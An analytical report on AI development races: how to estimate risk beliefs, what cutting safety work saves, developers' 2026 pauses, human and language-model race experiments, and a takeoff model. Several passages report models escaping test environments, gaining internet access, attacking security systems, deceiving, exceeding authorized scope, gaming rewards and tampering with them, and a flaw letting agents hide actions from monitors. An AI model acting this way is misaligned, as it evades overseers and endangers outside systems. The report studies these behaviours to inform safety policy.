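Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability can't distinguish randomness from ignorance. The paper's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. If you had to name a single probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three, because that is the proportion among the sides you have seen.

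Lohn calls the first of these figures Belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The second is Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. He suggests recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I]

Here C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't be, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the corresponding single probability is C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case she thinks hardly any of the relevant evidence exists yet.

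Lohn applies this to the starting estimates of FRI's two groups, 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics. The concerned group could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. FRI didn't ask for the extra numbers, so nobody knows whether the groups meant this. Lohn doubts it, because each group's arguments suggest that it had evidence for its own side. He recommends also asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

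Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they have no evidence either way about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they are certain that the rest is "no catastrophe", one common rule gives a combined Belief of only 4.2%, because both have strong evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can disagree and sometimes give strange results. People have also had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating their own ignorance.

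An analyst can use a triplet in a race model by calculating the results at both ends of its range. Suppose that cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, and that a developer's triplet for the risk of doing so is [0.1, 0.5, 0.4]. The single probability is 17%. In Han and colleagues' model this is below the 33% threshold, so unsafe development would be better for everyone in the race. At the Plausibility of 50%, everyone would do better if all of them developed safely, and there would be a case for regulation. The risk crosses the threshold when more than 58% of the ignorance is added to the Belief. To predict the developer's behavior, an analyst would have to estimate how much of the ignorance the developer adds, which is another parameter that nobody has measured.

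Separate triplets for a developer and its rival could still explain behavior that single probabilities can't. Suppose a developer knows its own safety work well but knows little about its rival's. It might give [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] for a disaster if it wins and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] for one if its rival wins. The single probabilities are 14% and 50%, so it would stay in the race even with no enmity. But it has no more evidence that its rival would cause a disaster than that it would cause one itself. If the rival let the developer inspect its safety work, and the developer found that work just as good as its own, the developer would lose its reason to race.

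## How much speed is gained by giving up safety

A developer has no reason to accept more risk unless doing so saves time, whatever it believes about catastrophe. Every race model therefore includes a tradeoff between safety and speed, which depends on how much time a developer saves by dropping a precaution and how much risk this adds.

Armstrong and colleagues define one unit of capability as the speed gained by dropping every precaution, which fixes the rate at which safety is traded for speed. Han and colleagues use v for the speed and p for the risk. Gan calculates how many months a lab saves by moving computing power into research, and how much risk each saved month adds. None of them measured the speed gained or the risk added. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely.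 That is plausible, but a model needs a number for how much faster it is.

The speed gained for a given increase in risk also differs between precautions. Suppose a month-long audit lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a one-day check lowers it by one point. A developer in a hurry would drop the audit first. Dropping the check as well would save only one more day and add ten times as much risk. In the Armstrong model, every cut gains the same speed for the same added risk, so the model can't represent a developer that drops only the precautions that take a lot of time and prevent little risk.

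### Release dates

Release frequency is the easiest behavior to observe. Segreto (2026) calculates in *The Release Clock* that the major developers together released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in early 2026.

Pooling the developers makes this figure misleading, because the interval can shrink when more companies join, even if none of them speeds up. Eight developers that each release a model every 64 days produce the same eight-day interval as two that each release one every 16 days. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) looks at five developers separately and finds that only two were speeding up.

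Even those two may not have cut any precautions, since training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year and a company can split one large improvement into several small releases. SwiftAlerts was checking a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, that developers whose AI helps to improve itself should be releasing models faster. They would then gain speed without giving up safety. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. Release dates would help to estimate v only if companies published how much of each interval between releases they spent on safety work.

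### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter.

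Suppose an AI system takes a year to build. Six months of testing would bring the total to 18 months, and a week of testing would bring it to just over 12 months, so cutting the testing to a week makes development about 1.5 times as fast (v ≈ 1.5). In Han and colleagues' model, everyone would then be better off keeping the six months of testing if cutting it carried a risk above 32%.

But this assumes that all other work stops during the tests. If researchers start on the next model in the meantime, dropping the tests gets the current model to customers almost six months sooner without ending the race any sooner, so v is close to 1. A precaution slows the race only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date, and outsiders rarely know which steps those are.

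The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of how much testing gets done, since automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. Automation probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's shorter testing time, because the Financial Times also reported fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

More recently, OpenAI has given some models more time. On August 7, it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). A critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 1, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). The extra work up to that point therefore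 took at most about 25 days, and it delayed the release by less than that if Astra wouldn't have been ready on August 7 anyway. The planned release date was unclear, so outsiders can't work out the true delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but doesn't give the number of days for any stage. Even if it did, the delay between internal and public use would be hard to interpret, because employees can use a model to build its successor while customers wait for it. A long delay could mean that a developer is being careful or that it is keeping its best tools to itself.

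### Staff and computing power

No frontier developer appears to publish what share of its staff or computing power it devotes to safety. Gan assumes that labs put 5% of their computing power into safety research and 50% into capability research. Gan's model covers an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, a lab that moved the whole 5% into capability research would finish the takeoff about 16 days earlier, which makes v about 1.03.

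The gain is small because Gan also assumes that a lab must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. Meanwhile, the lab would learn about safety half as fast. The added risk depends on Gan's safety yield, the knowledge gained from a month of safety research, which nobody has measured either.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains a rare figure from a developer's own operations. It estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A developer that had to monitor everything would therefore have 20% more computing power for other work if it stopped. That would make v 1.2 if progress is proportional to computing power, or 1.1 with Gan's diminishing returns. OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, so it would gain less by stopping.

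The evidence on staff is thinner. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). This shows that safety work can displace a lot of other work, but here it mostly displaced product development. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, which is more relevant to the race, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left OpenAI, but we can't tell from this how many people still worked on safety there.

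The main problem with any such share is that some safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model practices tasks, called environments, and is rewarded for success. When Anthropic reviewed its environments, it flagged more than 10% for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Training on repaired tasks is likely to make a model both safer and more capable. An analyst who counts all of this work as safety will overstate the developer's sacrifice, and one who counts none of it will make the developer look more careless than it was.

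### The pauses of 2026

A pause seems to offer a direct measurement, because a developer gives up a known amount of time for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026:

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to the environments used in RL | About a month | Testing and repair of existing environments |
| OpenAI, announced in August | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
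| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Lower-risk RL |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until August 28. The September pause came after a model in training gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how long the pause lasted.

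No one has published figures for the revenue or position lost to any of these pauses. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. For a rough upper estimate, we can assume that OpenAI's two pauses delayed its finish by their full 25 days. At Gan's contest sensitivity, that would lower a 50% chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points. With the $970 billion prize implied by capital spending, the loss would be worth about $15 billion. The sensitivity and the prize are both very uncertain, so this is only a rough indication of how large the loss could be.

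A pause can delay a project by less than the length of the pause if staff use it for work they would have had to do anyway. It can also delay the project by more, because projects take time to restart. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had yet to be moved to more secure systems.

An analyst might measure the delay by comparing OpenAI's progress with its rivals' before and after. But leading models have recently held the lead for a median of only about seven weeks, so a two-week setback would be hard to see. Anthropic had also paused some of its training in the same period, which would hide part of the effect. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta. Meta might serve as a control, but one company is a very small control group.

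It is even harder to estimate how much speed OpenAI lost by deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope or tell users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deception than in the previous model.

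Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the news broke on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5. The timing suggests that canceling the release had a real commercial cost, but OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose all of the work. Customers also dislike software that misreports what it has done, so a company that cared only about profit might have canceled the release too. In that case, we can learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would give up for safety.

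These pauses are a poor guide to voluntary ones because most of them followed incidents. An incident makes a developer think the risk is higher, so it will give up more to reduce that risk. Suppose a developer would give up $1 billion for a month of safety work in normal times and $5 billion after an incident. If it pauses for a month after an incident, we learn that the month cost less than $5 billion. We don't learn whether it cost less than $1 billion, so we can't tell whether the developer would have paused without the incident.

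An incident also raises the legal and political risks of carrying on. Asianet Newsable reports a planned Senate hearing on rogue AI and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI may have paused partly to avoid something worse. But a sudden stop interrupts training that a planned pause could have worked around, so each day of it might cause more delay than a day of a voluntary pause.

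Anthropic's work earlier in the year is better evidence, because it came before the July incidents. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards, so it went back to an earlier version and discarded three days of training. In April, it froze its environments because it was creating them faster than it could check them. The three days are an unusually clear measure of how much a precaution delayed training, though they leave out the time Anthropic spent finding and fixing the problem.

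### Policies that depend on rivals

Developers have also written down what they would do if a rival were less careful. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, the company's commitment to pause applies only if it has a significant lead over competitors. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

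A developer that ties its precautions to its lead broadly fits the public-information version of the Armstrong model, where the leader's safety (s = Δ/e) rises in proportion to its lead. In the other two versions, a team's safety doesn't depend on its lead, so such a developer must think it can tell how far behind its rivals are.

The fit isn't exact. Anthropic's rule has a threshold, so a small change in the company's estimate of the lead could determine whether it pauses. The people who write these policies may also know the theory of AI races, in which case the resemblance isn't an independent test of the model.

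OpenAI's rule has a different trigger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. That could happen whether OpenAI is ahead or behind, so the rule doesn't correspond to Δ. It makes more sense as a judgment about how much risk OpenAI would add. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless release by OpenAI would have another 10% chance. If the risks are independent, OpenAI's release raises the total from 10% to 19%, so its precautions reduce risk nearly as much as they would without the rival's release. But if the danger is that the same criminals would use whichever system was available, OpenAI's release might add almost no risk.

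Stated rules are imperfect evidence of what developers will do. Anthropic had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, less than five months after version 3.0, though the new version kept an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter conceded that earlier wording about delaying development hadn't explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it any other way.

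A rule can also distort the information it depends on. GovAI reports that Anthropic was concerned that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. The new rule could create a similar problem, since a developer that doesn't want to pause has a reason to decide that its lead is small. In August, however, Anthropic paused some training even though it may not have had a significant lead, given how often the lead has changed hands. Its rule is therefore better read as a minimum level of caution than as a forecast of what it will do.

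### Whether rushed models are riskier

The quality of structural biologists' work falls by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each month they save, but that estimate relies on an archive with independent measures of quality. For AI, the nearest equivalents are incident records and tests of model behavior.

Counting incidents could easily give the wrong answer, because careful developers find a larger share of them. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 40 and detects 10%. The first would report 16 and the second four. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, after a broad review that another developer might not have carried out. Its detection had gaps too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research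 found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

Some incidents happen during safety work. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, models reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for those tests. A developer that skipped the tests would have avoided these incidents without being any safer.

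The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to connecting a missing precaution with harm. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since broadened its monitoring, and an analyst can use the cost of that change as a rough estimate of the cost of one precaution. The attack is also an example of what a related precaution, the product safeguards, might have prevented, but an analyst can't tell from one incident how often such attacks would happen without them.

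Simply comparing models by the time spent on safety work and the safety achieved is unreliable. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra had benefited from the extra weeks of safety work, but also from alignment research that had been under way for much longer, so the delay doesn't account for all of the improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on deception than the model before it, despite OpenAI's stricter requirements. More capable models can need more safety work just to stay as safe as their predecessors.

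The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to find out what flawed environments do to a model. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it was also willing to give advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

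This is good evidence that poorly checked environments can make a model more dangerous, and hurrying can produce such environments. It doesn't show how much risk ordinary hurrying adds, because the researchers chose only environments known to be flawed or vulnerable. A little over 10% of the environments in Anthropic's normal training mix had problems, and many of those problems were less serious.

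Developers could estimate the missing exchange rate between speed and safety by training otherwise identical models on mixes with different proportions of flawed environments, and recording how long it takes to find and repair the flawed ones. Suppose a month of checking reduced the flawed share from 10% to 2%, and this lowered the rate of attempted escapes in simulations from 5% to 1%. The exchange rate would then be four percentage points per month. To convert that into a probability of catastrophe, developers would still need to estimate how often attempted escapes would succeed and how much damage they would do.

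## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

A real developer's choices depend on the prize, the risk and the speed gained by cutting corners, and an analyst has to infer all three together. In an experiment, the researcher sets these values and tells the players what they are. The researcher then mainly has to measure how the players respond, such as whether they cut corners after a rival does.

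### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han's round-based race into an online game for two strangers. Each plays a company, and in every round both choose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe play also earns more within the round. Two unsafe players get 2 units each and two safe players get 1 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players split them.

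Only players who win or tie risk a setback, which comes at the end of the race and wipes out everything they earned in it. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

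Two players who always play safe earn 59 units each on average. Two who always play unsafe earn 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players would earn much more if they both played safe, but a player who always plays safe against someone who never does earns only about 5.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, although the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction. To measure attitudes to risk, participants were asked to choose one of six gambles, ranging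 from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment, and recruited players for it, after seeing the first results. Players in this treatment chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments. But 69% of players in the 10% treatment came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

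### What the players responded to

Because their preregistered predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The table compares their fullest regression with the type of model they had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. A coefficient b multiplies the odds of unsafe play by exp(b), so a positive b means more unsafe play.

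| Predictor of unsafe play | Fullest regression | Registered model | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent played unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | Same direction throughout, but the size is uncertain |
| Each step ahead, after both played safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) | Weak, and the sign changes in other situations |
| Player chose unsafe in round 1 | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included | Weak |
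| Player chose unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) | Depends on the model |
| Riskier gamble chosen beforehand | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.045 (p = 0.15) | No sign of an effect |

The response to the opponent is the most reliable of these findings. Someone who would play unsafe half the time after the opponent plays safe would do so 65% of the time after the opponent plays unsafe, according to the first column, or 57% according to the second. Part of this difference may arise because a player who likes to play unsafe provokes the opponent into doing the same, and then appears to be following the opponent's lead. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

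The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players chose safe development, and it is no longer significant if the regression omits the first-round choice. After a round in which the player chose unsafe and the opponent safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. A fear of falling behind could still be present without showing up in this result, because unsafe play moves players ahead, so the leaders include many who would have played unsafe anyway.

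### The evolutionary model and its noise

Fernández Domingos and Han also tried to reproduce the results with a simulated population that uses four strategies. Two of them always play safe or always play unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move and differ only in whether they start safe or unsafe. Players occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and adopt that person's strategy with probability:

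1/(1 + exp(−βd))

Here d is how much more the other strategy earns, and β is the intensity of selection, which is low when imitation is noisy. If another strategy earns 20 units more, a player with β = 2 is almost certain to adopt it, while a player with β = 0.01 adopts it with a probability of 55%. Players also try strategies at random, at a rate the researchers fixed at 5% for the fit.

The best-fitting β was 0.01. At β = 2, and with less random experimentation, the model predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, which is very different from what people did. The model therefore comes close to the experimental results only when earnings hardly matter to the simulated players. The fit is also weak evidence that people use these four strategies, because the model had only three treatments to match. An analyst couldn't use this β in a model of real developers,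 because it is defined per unit of the experiment's money.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves and compared them with 340 of the human players. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and three from Google's Gemini Flash line, so most were smaller and cheaper than their developers' best. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

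The models also responded to risk in different ways:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Opus 5 went further than any of these, playing unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%.

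GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but averages don't show how much people differ from each other. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. All of Opus 5's races fit just two of these patterns, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fit none of them.

Pham and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each kind of player to see what drove its choices. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. The 43% for Opus 5 is misleading because both copies were reacting to the same risk level, so each one's move predicted the other's even if neither was responding to the other.

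Small changes in the instructions affected play far more than any human trait did. Describing a model's character as risk-loving instead of very cautious raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a similar problem in a simulated US–China crisis, where language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how researchers framed the scenario.

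Pham and colleagues tested whether a language model could follow the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round correctly every time. It worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Nobody has shown that the seven models did better, so they may have made their choices without understanding what was at stake. For now, language models are more useful for finding flaws in an experiment before people take part than for replacing them.

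### What carries over to real developers

The largest difference from a real race is that a setback affects only the player who has it. In the Armstrong model, a disaster also harms the teams that lose. Here, a losing player keeps its earnings however reckless the winner was, so losing can protect a player. At 90% maximum risk, a player who starts safe and then copies an opponent who always plays unsafe stays half a step behind and earns about 17 units on average. A player who always plays unsafe against the same opponent earns 7.

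Other experiments have used shared losses. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one in which six people receive €40 each and must together contribute €120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, they may lose whatever they have kept. At a 90% chance of loss, members of a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep €4 each, compared with €20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target. Even so, only about half the groups reached the target.

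Whether a shared threat makes people more cooperative is unclear. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* found that it did, in a game that participants played once a day for 28 days. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, found no effect in a different game. An analyst therefore can't assume that people's response to private risk would be larger, or smaller, if everyone shared the damage.

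The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2, and a player gained about 3p by choosing unsafe development in a single round. People might think harder about a choice worth billions, or feel more pressure to match a rival.

Ordinary participants may be a better guide to how decision makers behave than one would expect. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examined a comparison of experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 cases. However, small samples can hide real differences, and these results don't show how executives would behave in an AI race.

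Companies also make decisions in groups, with investors and safety staff arguing for different things. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development that academics have been refining since 2019. People play it around a table, which is closer to how a company decides, but the game isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of a rival's move.

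People's behavior may also depend on how the rival is described and whether they know when the game will end. In a bidding contest with 1,395 participants, *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) found that people held back more against a rival described as an optimizing machine than against one labelled human. The description didn't change how they reacted to the rival's pace, so reactions to pace may be more stable than the general willingness to escalate. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* found that people reciprocate more when they don't know when a game will end. AI developers don't know when their race will end either, so the experiment resembles the real race in that respect.

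### Which parameters an experiment can supply

The researcher tells the players what the prize is worth and how likely a catastrophe is, so an experiment can't measure what developers believe about either. The rules also largely determine enmity. If two players always choose unsafe development for nine rounds and one gets an extra half step ahead, the winner has about 118 units before the setback and the loser about 18. A player therefore gets about 15% as much when the rival wins as when they win themselves, so the payoffs alone put enmity at about 0.85, whoever the players are.

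An experiment can provide an estimate of responsiveness, meaning how much a developer's safety depends on its rival's last move or on its position in the race. If two developers each cut corners on 50% of releases after the other has been careful and 65% after the other has cut corners, both would end up cutting corners about 59% of the time. If one of them committed to being careful every time, the other's rate would fall to 50%. With the weaker estimate of 57% in place of 65%, the rate would fall only from 54% to 50%.

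This number bears on a theoretical model by University of Chicago researchers, which, according to the university, predicts that competitors will slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. How much they slow down determines whether such a commitment is worth making. Not every race model has a parameter for this response. Gan fixes the share of computing power that labs use for safety, so a lab in that model can respond to a rival's safety cuts only by changing its speed. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every lab, the labs increase the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit.

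### How to test whether the results transfer

A better experiment would have the same game played by people who help decide when AI companies release models and by a larger group from the general public. A computer would randomly choose which player starts a step behind. After warning players that it might do so, it would also make the opponent's moves from a randomly chosen script, so those moves couldn't be reactions to the player's own. In half the races, a setback for the winner would wipe out both players' earnings. The two options should have neutral names, because people who work in AI may avoid anything called "unsafe" when researchers are watching.

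If fifty company participants made eight choices each, with half of the choices following an unsafe move, the margin of error on their average response would be about 10 percentage points. This would distinguish a 15-point response from no response, but not from a 7-point one. In some sessions, three colleagues could decide together, to test whether groups respond differently from individuals.

If the public and AI staff responded alike in the game, researchers could recruit the public instead of staff, but they still wouldn't know whether the game predicts what companies do. To find out, they could ask the same staff, in confidence, how many days of testing their company would cut if a particular rival released a stronger model. They could then compare the answers with what happened after the next such release. Five AI companies that each faced four such releases a year would provide 20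 comparisons, enough to reveal a large mismatch but not a small one.

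## What happens when the numbers are put into the models

Imprecise estimates of the race parameters matter less if a model leads to the same conclusion for every plausible value, so it is useful to try different values and see which conclusions change. Gan has done this in the most detail, for three labs racing through the last stage of AI development.

### Gan's takeoff model

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months. As AI takes over more of the research, the same computing power also produces faster progress, until it is ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff. A lab that spends 50% of its computing power on capability research therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the takeoff and only three for the second.

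The danger comes partly from using a capable AI and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A lab that slows down has more knowledge when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer at that stage. Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

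| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs, n | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project, for a different policy |
| Research share when labs race | 50% | Assumption |
| Prize share, π | 0.5 | Assumption |
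| Monthly discount rate, r | 0.25% | Assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumption |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 a month | Chosen so that labs race at the assumed research share |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave its figures as judgments in a worked example. Its 40% figure was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan applies this figure to a year-long pause in capability research and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. None of the inputs is a statistical estimate, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

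### The racing condition

Let V be how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At a research share of 50%, V is 0.083. If all three labs took a month longer, the hazard would fall from 1.39 to 1.30, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%.

A lab that delays alone lowers the industry's hazard by only a third as much, which raises the lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. But the delay also lowers that payoff by 0.25% because the rewards come a month later, and by 2.5% because the lab's chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. The gain and the losses cancel out, so the lab has no reason to change its speed.

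With n labs, the gain is V/n and the loss is r + κ(n − 1)π/n. Setting them equal and multiplying by n gives the racing condition:

V = nr + κ(n − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. A racing lab will accept a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least that much.

If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning would fall, and each would benefit from the others' delay. The labs would then want to keep slowing down until V = r, or 0.0025, which is about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab requires.

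### Why the fit gives only κπ

Gan calculates V from the takeoff model, assumes that labs race at a 50% research share, and works backward to find how strong the contest must be. Because Gan assumed the 50% share, the model can't be evidence that labs race this hard.

Working backward also can't determine κ and π separately, because they appear in the condition only as a product. The fit gives κπ = 0.0375, so Gan has to assume a prize share before calculating κ. Each row of the table below satisfies the racing condition equally well.

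| Prize share π | Contest sensitivity κ | Chance of winning for a lab a year ahead of two level rivals | Commercial enmity | Rivals' response if one lab slows a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.050 | 48% | 0.90 | They slow down |
| 0.50 | 0.075 | 55% | 0.75 | None |
| 0.40 | 0.094 | 61% | 0.67 | They speed up |

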